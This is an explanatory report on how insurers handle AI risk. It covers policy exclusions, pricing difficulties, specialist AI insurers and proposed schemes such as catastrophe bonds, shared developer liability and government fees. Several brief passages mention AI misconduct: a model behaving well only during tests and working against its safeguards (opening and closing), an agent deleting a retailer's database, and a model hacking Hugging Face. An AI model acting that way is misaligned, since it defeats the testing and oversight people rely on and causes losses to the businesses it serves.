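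Neither case prepares insurers for a model that works against its own safeguards. Cyber insurers deal with adaptive attackers outside the client's company, and nuclear insurers deal with equipment that has no aims of its own. A frontier developer has to guard against such attackers and also against its own model, which might behave well only during tests. An insurer could require surprise tests and security that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it would have no claims history from which to estimate how much risk those precautions removed.

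## What insurers now cover and what they refuse

Most of the insurance that businesses have against AI losses comes from policies that never mention AI. Lawyers call this silent cover. Whether such a policy pays depends on how well its general wording fits the accident. A July 2026 report estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, published the report with co-authors from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

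Insurers are now starting to exclude AI from ordinary policies, and a few sell policies written for it.

### Which ordinary policies might pay

| Policy | An AI loss it may pay for | An AI loss it usually won't |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An AI-controlled machine injures a visitor | A customer loses only money |
| Professional liability | An accountant passes an AI error on to a client | The accountant's own lost income |
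| Technology errors and omissions | A software company's AI product fails its client | A retailer's bought-in AI tool makes a mistake |
| Cyber | A criminal uses AI to break into the network | The company's chatbot defames somebody |

According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cyber policies may cover attacks that use AI, but they generally don't cover liability arising from AI. Technology policies come closer to covering that liability, but Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* points out that insurers wrote them before products gave unpredictable answers.

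The clinic in the earlier example could claim on its cyber policy whether or not the attacker used a model. The retailer whose agent deleted its database might have no cover for its $2.5 million loss, even though none of its policies excludes AI. Nobody broke into its network, general liability policies usually don't cover lost data, and technology policies are for companies that sell technology. CSIS reports that after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July, security chiefs were advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, an agent's actions may not count as a user's.

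The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marked about 80% of the 112 combinations as excluded. That figure overstates the gap, because 98 combinations, or 88%, would be excluded even if each risk were fully covered by exactly one policy. A Gallagher Re survey of actual losses is more informative. One in five insurance professionals surveyed said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

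Silent cover weakens the incentive to use AI carefully because the premium doesn't depend on how a business uses it. A retailer that lets an AI agent delete anything pays the same as one that makes an employee approve every deletion. Silent cover can also fail when a business needs it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. AI companies face similar claims over chatbots.

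### How the exclusions spread

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published six forms that exclude generative AI, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Insurers could use them from January 2026.

Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of the forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third removes it for injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. The definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code, so it applies to every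 frontier model.

Insurers adopted the AI exclusion forms quickly. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April 2026. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 exclusion records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force.

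Those figures count filings rather than policies, so a company that files three forms in 45 states creates 135 records. In another count, from Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. An approved form doesn't change coverage until an insurer attaches it to a policy. AIG secured the right to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that it might not be clear how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI.

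Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that, outside general liability, insurers have begun adding AI exclusions and sub-limits to cyber, professional and directors' policies. With a sub-limit, a $10 million policy might pay only $250,000 for an AI loss. ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

The new ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how broadly that phrase applies. If a ladder maker uses a chatbot to draft its safety instructions and a customer falls, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

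CSIS objects that under Berkley's wording a business could lose its cover over a mere accusation. The criticism is fair, but people who sue usually want an insurer to pay them, so they would have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. Insurers would then learn less about the accidents AI causes.

### Why insurers find AI hard to price

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern the risk itself: how random the losses are, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses happen, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as the customer. Two concern whether premiums can be adequate and whether coverage limits are acceptable. The last two are whether cover is legal and whether it is consistent with public policy.

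In October 2025, the Geneva Association found that generative AI failed three of these criteria outright and had significant problems with five more. Two of the three failed criteria concern the largest possible loss and unequal information between insurer and insured. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Insurers lack reliable figures for either.

To show how widely losses vary, CSIS cites a C$812 award over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to AI confidently producing false content, but criminals made the deepfake on purpose, and Anthropic settled over copying pirated books. An insurer would price these risks separately. The claims history for each is still short, though it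 is growing quickly. American lawsuits over generative AI rose 137% between 2024 and 2025.

The largest possible loss is a harder problem, because one faulty model can hurt many policyholders at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million AI loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

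Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and a single fault would hit them all. The average payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. It has to keep nearly $1 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the insurer must charge about $60 million a year for cover that pays out $10 million on average. Signing up another 1,000 users of the same model doubles the possible payout instead of spreading the risk.

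An insurer that refuses to cover the developer is still exposed to this through the developer's customers, and it has no right to inspect a developer it doesn't cover.

Insurers often can't see how their customers use AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collected little information about AI use and relied mostly on opinion. Cyber insurers had the same difficulty assessing their clients' security. Restricted releases add to the problem because insurers can't test a model such as Claude Mythos.

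The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expected a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. They are probably right about everyday errors, because claims will give insurers the data they lack within a few years, but there are no claims to learn from for a disaster that has never happened.

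### What CSIS proposes

CSIS wants governments to fix these problems in stages, starting with a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. Companies would report anonymously in return for some legal protection. A later law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

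Second, state insurance commissioners and federal agencies would form a working group. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least learn of the gap before an accident.

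Third, Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that would pay only after the industry's own money ran out. Fourth, governments would license private bodies to verify AI systems, as Connecticut plans to do, and speed up work on the standards those bodies use.

Fathom, the non-profit that developed the fourth idea, funded the study. Weil worries that certifiers would be lenient. CSIS responds by pointing to public licences for verifiers and bans on their staff owning shares in the companies they check, but developers would still choose their own verifiers. The database is the stronger proposal, and even sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report such data. The database would help insurers price a coding agent's mistakes much sooner than it would help them price a $100 billion disaster.

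### Policies written for AI

Trout describes exclusions as an opening for specialists, and several have entered the market.

| Provider | Whom it covers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies with certified AI agents, such as the voice-AI company ElevenLabs | Agents' failures |
| Armilla | Businesses whose models it can assess | Errors, poor performance, regulatory violations |
| Testudo | Medium and large businesses using generative AI | Lawsuits, including over copyright and injuries |
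| Munich Re | Developers, and businesses with in-house AI | Performance below an agreed level |
| AXA XL | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative models | Tampered training data, infringement, breaches of EU AI rules |

Some of these providers inspect what they insure. AIUC requires certification under its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter. Armilla requires continuing checks on a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Munich Re, which has sold its product since 2018, agrees on a target with the customer, such as an error rate of 2%, and pays if the model does worse. Such targets work well for mistakes that happen often enough to measure.

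Larger insurers are changing their ordinary policies too. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask how a client governs its AI before offering cover.

Coverage limits are low. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Either would easily be enough for the retailer, and an insurer could refuse to cover the agent unless an employee had to approve its deletions. But if one model failed, 1,000 customers with $50 million policies could together claim $50 billion, which is a good reason to keep limits low.

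Businesses that rely on someone else's model can still struggle to find cover. AXA XL's policy extension leaves out companies that merely use services such as ChatGPT. Mosaic, another specialist insurer, covers some software with AI built in but not the risks of large language models, which one of its executives called "too much of a black box", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

Insurance for customers also puts little pressure on developers. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but that right is still subject to the limits in the customer's contract. After paying the retailer's $2.5 million claim, the insurer could recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic.

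### Cover for the developers

Frontier developers have much less insurance than their size would suggest. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a repost of the article). Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models.

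OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore considering using investors' money to meet future claims. Semafor reported that OpenAI had raised about $60 billion at the time and Anthropic $32 billion. Anthropic was already paying part of its copyright settlement from its own funds. Both had also reportedly looked at captive insurers, which are owned by the company they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks. These accounts describe discussions and don't show that either OpenAI or Anthropic set up a fund.

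Self-insurance doesn't create moral hazard, since the developer still pays for its own accidents, but it doesn't add any money from outside. A captive, which is an insurer the developer owns, might protect victims by keeping cash away from the developer's other creditors. If the captive bought reinsurance, somebody outside the company would have to assess the risk, which the developer otherwise assesses itself.

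A year later, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). EconoTimes reported that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

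Insurers' capacity to pay claims and their expertise in AI risk limit cover in different ways. CSIS reports that a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for familiar risks such as property damage and marine cargo, far more than OpenAI's $300 million. At that level, the obstacle was more likely uncertainty about the risk than a shortage of money. But insurers would not have enough money to cover a $1 trillion disaster, however well they understood AI.

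Developers may also not want much insurance. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, as Mowshowitz noted, so a $300 million policy would cover a loss equal to about 0.2% of its cash.

### Is a refusal useful information?

In *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, Sellers reports that Liberty's cyber chief called the warning in Anthropic's prospectus "a signal". Insurers lose money when they are wrong, so their reluctance deserves more weight than a commentator's opinion. Governments can at least infer from it that insurers won't pay for most of a disaster.

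An insurer's refusal to cover AI risks is weak evidence that a particular developer is dangerous. Suppose half of all developers are careless. If insurers refused 90% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones, a refusal would raise the chance that a developer was careless from 50% to 82%. If they refused all the careless ones and 95% of the careful ones, a refusal would raise it only to 51%. The present market looks more like the second case, because standard exclusions apply however careful a business is, and insurers file them for builders and plumbers as well as technology companies.

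Frontier developers can carry on activities they can't fully insure. Anthropic, for example, takes in billions despite the gaps in its cover. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited", which may be true of a contractor whose clients demand proof of insurance.

A slightly larger insurance market would not do much to monitor AI developers. If an insurer with a $300 million policy faced a 2% yearly chance of paying the full amount, halving that chance would save it $3 million a year on average, enough to justify a $2 million inspection. But the insurer would lose the same $300 million in a $100 billion disaster as in a $300 million lawsuit, so it would mostly look for the causes of ordinary lawsuits.

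When insurers refuse to cover a developer, the effect depends on the developer's assets. A wealthy company still has reason to be careful because it has assets to lose, while a start-up with few assets had little reason even before the refusal. Either can release a model without an insurer's approval.

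## Compulsory insurance and shared funds for catastrophic losses

A government could require companies to have insurance against catastrophes before they train or release frontier models. It could also make investors or rival developers pay for losses too large for one developer to cover, or pay for them itself. The main proposals differ in who pays, when and how much, so they give developers different incentives.

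| Design | Who pays, and when | Up to | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow insurance mandate | Developers pay premiums every year; their insurer pays after a disaster | $2bn or more each | Precautions the insurer can check |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers pay investors every year; investors lose their money after a disaster | $350m–$500m at first, perhaps $3bn–$5bn later | A good score on a safety index |
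| Shared residual liability | Rival developers pay after a disaster, once its cause can't | The rest of the loss | Watching and helping rivals |
| State insurer | Developers pay a fee for each training run; the government pays after a disaster | No stated limit | Smaller or safer training runs |
| Minimum assets | The developer pays after a disaster | The required amount | Being rich enough to pay |

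To compare these schemes, suppose an AI agent does $100 billion of damage and courts hold its developer responsible for all of it. The developer has $30 billion that victims can collect, and each of its four rivals has at least as much. Without any scheme, the developer pays $30 billion and the victims bear the other $70 billion. On the invented care curve from earlier, a developer with $30 billion to lose spends $91 million a year on care and has a 1.67% yearly risk of causing such a loss. A developer that would bear the full loss spends $693 million a year and has a 0.5% risk.

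### Insurance for a few developers

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, biological and similar weapons, or widespread failures of AI agents. A developer couldn't insure itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, because it would be judging its own risk.

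Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell this cover. Some told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, but Trout expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, as American nuclear insurers do. Trout expects a mutual to be cheaper, because it would return any surplus to its members, and better informed, because developers could lend it engineers. Even at 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026.

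A broader law might require many developers and AI users to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers could supply this much more easily, but Trout thinks it would achieve little. Insurers would compete for new customers with low prices and wait for claims to show them the real risk. They would also spread their attention over many small policies and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, while the largest developers insured themselves through captives. Cover with a low limit also may not make policyholders any more careful.

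Suppose the developer in the example has $20 billion of cover, Trout's estimate of the commercial maximum. This assumption is generous, because the estimate comes from familiar risks such as airlines. The insurer pays $20 billion and the developer pays $30 billion, which leaves victims $50 billion short. If the premium fully reflects the developer's care, the developer behaves as if it had $50 billion at stake, spends $347 million and runs a 1% risk. With the $2 billion minimum, it would spend only $123 million. The case for such a small policy therefore depends mostly on what a specialised insurer would do besides setting a price, such as inspecting developers and paying for safety research.

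Weil would have the insurance pay only after the company had spent its own assets. The order of payment makes no difference in a $100 billion loss, which takes the developer's $30 billion either way. In a $20 billion accident, however, the developer loses nothing if the insurer pays first, but pays the full $20 billion under Weil's arrangement. Trout answers that moral hazard may not be the biggest problem. If start-ups neglect safety because they fear bankruptcy, protecting them from financial distress could be more important.

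A mutual with so few members would also struggle to build up enough money. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly risk of a $20 billion claim. To cover expected claims, each would pay $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total, so the mutual would need 20 years without a disaster to save enough for one payout. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) favour a mutual but don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of its money. In its early years, the mutual might have to collect most of a large claim from the other members.

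### Bonds that investors lose after a disaster

Investors have far more money than insurers do. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes to draw on that money with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors every year. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards compensation.

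Investors want much more than their expected loss in return for a risk like this. If *L* is the share of their money they expect to lose each year and *m* is the extra reward they demand, the yearly payment is

*L + mL*.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, compared with the usual 2 to 5 for existing catastrophe bonds. They arrive at a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the cover. At that rate, five developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

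The contract must define exactly what counts as a disaster. Paying only after a court award would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the payout might not match the harm. The investors could also pay once AI losses across the industry passed some total, which would avoid arguments over blame but give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two options, so that a measurable event sets the money aside and a court decision releases it.

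An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would link the developer's payments to its safety practices. Suppose a developer is responsible for $1 billion of the bonds, and a better score halves the expected loss from 2% to 1%. With a multiple of 5, its yearly payment falls from $120 million to $60 million. With insurance priced at the expected loss, the same improvement would save it only $10 million. Because bonds cost so much more than insurance priced this way, they can reward care more strongly for each dollar of cover.

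The bonds' effect is still limited because they cover so little of the loss. At the market's initial size of $500 million, they would pay for 0.5% of the loss in the example. If the market reached $5 billion and one developer's disaster used up all of it, the victims would recover $35 billion. With a $1 billion share and an index that perfectly tracked its care, the developer would spend $182 million a year and run a 1.4% risk.

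Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because the issuer has to hold the full amount in advance. An AI disaster could also lower technology share prices just as investors lost money on their bonds. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that if the bonds didn't sell, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might equally mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

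### When rivals pay the rest

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. The idea comes from American state guaranty funds, which charge the surviving insurers when one fails. In the example, the four rivals would cover the unpaid $70 billion, or $17.5 billion each if they split it equally, and the victims would recover everything.

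The developer still has $30 billion to lose, so its reasons for taking care haven't changed. But its rivals now have reason to make it safer. If it raised its safety spending from $91 million to $693 million, its rivals' expected bill would fall by $817 million a year. The developer's own expected losses would fall by $350 million, so it would need another $252 million to cover the cost. Each rival would save only $204 million, so none would pay the $252 million alone, but any two would gain by sharing it.

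Friedman expects companies to respond with joint safety agreements, shared tools or a mutual insurer. Large American law firms have formed mutual insurers even though they compete and can buy ordinary insurance. But AI developers probably have more to lose than law firms by letting rivals inspect their work.

Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, so safer companies would pay less. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its AI revenue, similar to how American regulators charge banks for deposit insurance. Those figures are easy to collect, but they measure a company's size better than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its safety budget would pay the same share if those figures stayed the same.

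The plan could create its own moral hazard if rivals started paying too soon. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has first. But Friedman also considers exceptions for a company whose failure would set back safety work. If rivals stepped in once the bill reached $20 billion, the developer in the example would have only $20 billion at stake and would spend nothing on care.

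Friedman proposes treating the help as a loan and denying the developer government grants and legal safe harbours afterwards. A loan keeps the full incentive only if the company can later repay it. Friedman also argues that rivals, rather than victims, would bear the cost of any remaining moral hazard, so rivals would watch each other more closely.

A very large bill could also bankrupt some of the rivals. The Price–Anderson Act avoids this by limiting what each reactor owner pays, but a similar limit for AI would again leave victims of the largest disasters without full compensation.

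### A fee paid to the government

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the disasters that private companies can't. Developers would have to join the program before training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run, which would work as a tax on risk.

American nuclear operators used to pay the government a fee for its promise to cover catastrophic losses. The fee was based on a plant's maximum power, so it gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely once it was built. Trout wants a fee that rises and falls with the risk, but government officials know much less about new models than developers do. To fill that gap, Trout would survey independent experts and developers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

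The method pays people for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of respondents put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000, but respondents had predicted that only 20% would, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more widespread than others do, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a bonus, as long as most other people are honest too.

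Developers would still want to report low risks, since that would reduce their fees. Trout suggests that the government ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and make sure that most respondents are independent. A developer that understated the risk could then lower only its rivals' fees.

In the example, private insurers might pay the first $20 billion and the government the other $80 billion. If both charged prices that fully reflected the developer's care, it would spend the ideal $693 million. If both based their prices only on the size of the training run, the developer would spend nothing, because it would keep its $30 billion whatever happened. Its yearly risk would then be 2%, higher than with no scheme. It might train fewer models to reduce its $2 billion yearly bill, but training them more carefully would not reduce the bill.

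Trout would use the fees to support safety research, with a formula that gives more to projects that several developers support. A project would receive

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²*,

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. Recall the $300 million safety technique that none of five developers would pay for alone, although each would save $100 million from it. If each contributed $12 million, the formula would bring the total to $300 million, with the government adding $240 million. A project with only one contributor would get nothing extra. Developers could abuse the formula by making small contributions to each other's favourite projects, so Trout would need rules against that too.

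### Requiring developers to own more

The government could also let a company develop frontier models only if it had enough assets to pay for a disaster. In 2005, Shavell compared asset requirements with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement doesn't transfer any risk, so it doesn't create moral hazard, and nobody has to set a premium. But it excludes companies with too little money instead of making them safer.

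If the requirement were $100 billion, the developer in the example would have to raise another $70 billion or leave the industry. A $20 billion requirement would not affect the developer, which would already meet it.

Shavell proved that the best asset requirement is lower than the possible harm. On the invented curve, a developer with $90 billion would spend $640 million on care, and society's yearly costs would be only about $3 million above the minimum. Lowering the requirement from $100 billion to $90 billion would add little to those costs, and it might admit a developer whose system was worth hundreds of millions more than it cost society. The case for lowering the requirement weakens with each further reduction, because poorer developers take much less care.

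The result also depends on whether a company's precautions make an accident less likely, as in Shavell's model, or less severe. Kim and Koh studied the second case in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that it could be best to bar everyone who couldn't pay for the harm in full from the activity.

In Shavell's model, requiring insurance is better than requiring a minimum level of assets if insurers can observe care, because a company without much money can still take part and pay for its risk through the premium. If insurers can't observe care, requiring insurance may be worse, since it reduces what a careless company has to lose. The table shows the same trade-off for the $100 billion loss.

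| Scheme | Victims recover | Yearly risk if others fully reward care | Yearly risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30bn | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| Mandate with $20bn of cover | $50bn | 1% | 1.67% |
| $5bn of catastrophe bonds | $35bn | 1.4% | 1.67% |
| Shared residual liability | $100bn | 0.5% | 1.67% |
| $20bn of insurance, then the government | $100bn | 0.5% | 2% |
| $100bn asset requirement | $100bn, if the developer qualifies | 0.5% | 0.5% |

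A government could combine several of these. Weil would require insurance for losses that insurers can afford, then make all frontier developers share losses above that level, up to a limit, with the government covering the rest. In the example, the developer might pay $30 billion, insurers $20 billion, the four rivals up to $10 billion each, and taxpayers the last $10 billion. Trout and colleagues add that a government that promises help in advance can ask for something in return, such as better security.

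### What if the price is wrong?

Premiums, bond payments and government fees all depend on an estimate of the risk. If insurers and the government's experts both thought a disaster was a tenth as likely as it really was, even a perfectly designed fee would be a tenth of what it should be. The developer would treat a $100 billion loss like a $10 billion one and spend nothing on care.

Trout replies that insurers usually do reasonably well with risks they know about, even very uncertain ones, and badly with those they have overlooked. During the coronavirus pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because their models already included pandemics. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't planned for long lockdowns and had heavy losses. A law that named particular AI catastrophes would at least make insurers study them, but it wouldn't help with a catastrophe that neither lawmakers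 nor insurers had thought of.

Weil argues that insurers don't need an exact probability and can charge more when a model is hard to assess, which gives its developer a reason to be more open. But Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, a larger one costs the insurer no more. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

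The government survey, by contrast, is vulnerable to mistakes that most experts share, because its bonuses only reward them for answering honestly. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

### Cooperation that helps customers, and cooperation that doesn't

Several designs need competitors to work together, which antitrust law often restricts. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. Trout points out that American law exempts insurers from many federal antitrust rules, but not from the rule against boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a new developer. But the exemption covers only the business of insurance, so it might not protect an agreement between developers to delay their next models.

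Friedman thinks courts would probably accept a genuine safety agreement, but favors writing an exemption into the law to remove any doubt. The exemption would need careful limits, because five established developers could set safety conditions that a smaller sixth developer couldn't afford to meet, and it would be hard to tell whether they did so to prevent accidents or to keep their customers.

Under the government scheme, developers could agree to understate the risk in the survey. Trout proposes heavy fines for doing so, rewards for whistleblowers and a ban on private surveys just before the official one. These rules might work against explicit agreements, but they would be less effective against companies that all knew, without discussing it, that low estimates suited them.

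A compulsory insurer might also lobby to limit victims' rights, since it would pay out less if courts recognised fewer claims. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced the major changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s, and adds that victims' lawyers lobby too. Still, a mutual insurer owned by the largest AI companies could have more lobbying power than most ordinary insurers.

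### Foreign developers and free models

A country can require a foreign developer to have insurance before selling access to its model there. The country has much less control once anyone can download the model. Fast Company Middle East reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026 and then published its full weights. Someone in another country can run a copy without further contact with Moonshot.

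Shared liability works badly across borders. If a foreign developer with no assets in the United States caused the $100 billion loss, American developers might have to pay all of it, although they couldn't inspect the company responsible. If the scheme left foreign companies out, the victims might get nothing. A high fee on training runs could also encourage developers to train their models in countries that don't charge one.

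The developer of a free model may be too poor to compensate its victims, even those in its own country. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving software away shouldn't excuse a lack of care, just as courts no longer excuse charities that carelessly injure people. That would let victims sue, but the developer might still be unable to pay them.

Weil would require a developer's insurer to reassess the risk before the developer published a model's weights. The insurer could then raise the premium or refuse cover. But insurers usually renew policies every year, and copies of the model might still be in use long after the developer had closed. Trout's fee has an advantage here because the government collects it when the model is trained, so collection doesn't depend on the developer surviving. The government would still have to guess how people would use the model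 for years afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes another partial solution in a model bill for American states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, including harm from models whose weights they had released. If several developers had helped build a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, and that developer could reclaim the others' shares. If a small developer modified a richer company's model and the result caused catastrophic harm, victims could therefore sue the richer company. They would still go unpaid if nobody who built the model had enough money.

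### What lawmakers have proposed

The model *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) starts from the finding that a catastrophe could be too large for any single victim or business using AI to absorb or insure. Most of these schemes depend on courts holding the developer responsible, so the bill's strict liability would help them. The failed Illinois liability shield would have hindered them.

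*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would provide some of what an insurance scheme needs, including licensed outside inspectors for the largest developers. Weil says Congress would have to amend the bill to connect these inspections to insurance. The bill also defines a "critical safety incident" to include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model. Bond investors could use a definition like that as an early trigger, although a theft might not lead to a disaster.

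### Extinction

No insurer, bond, rival developer or government could compensate anyone after human extinction, so any financial incentive has to work before the disaster. A developer also can't meet an asset requirement by promising to pay people who would no longer exist.

Trout's government fee could do that, because developers pay it whether or not a disaster happens. Trout acknowledges that the government couldn't pay for extinction either, so for that risk the fee is just a tax. With the earlier figures, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would justify a fee of $80 billion. That is closer to what a developer could pay than the $8 trillion award under Weil's punitive damages.

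It would still keep the developer in the example from training its model. But if the risk were one in 10 million, the fee would be only $8 billion, which the developer could afford. No survey or safety test can yet reliably tell those two risks apart, so the decision to allow the model would depend on an unknown probability.

Weil and Trout both argue that many precautions against smaller disasters also make extinction less likely. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents could reduce both risks. An insurer with money at stake would therefore reduce some risks it could never cover. Their argument is plausible for a system whose faults appear early, but much less so for one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
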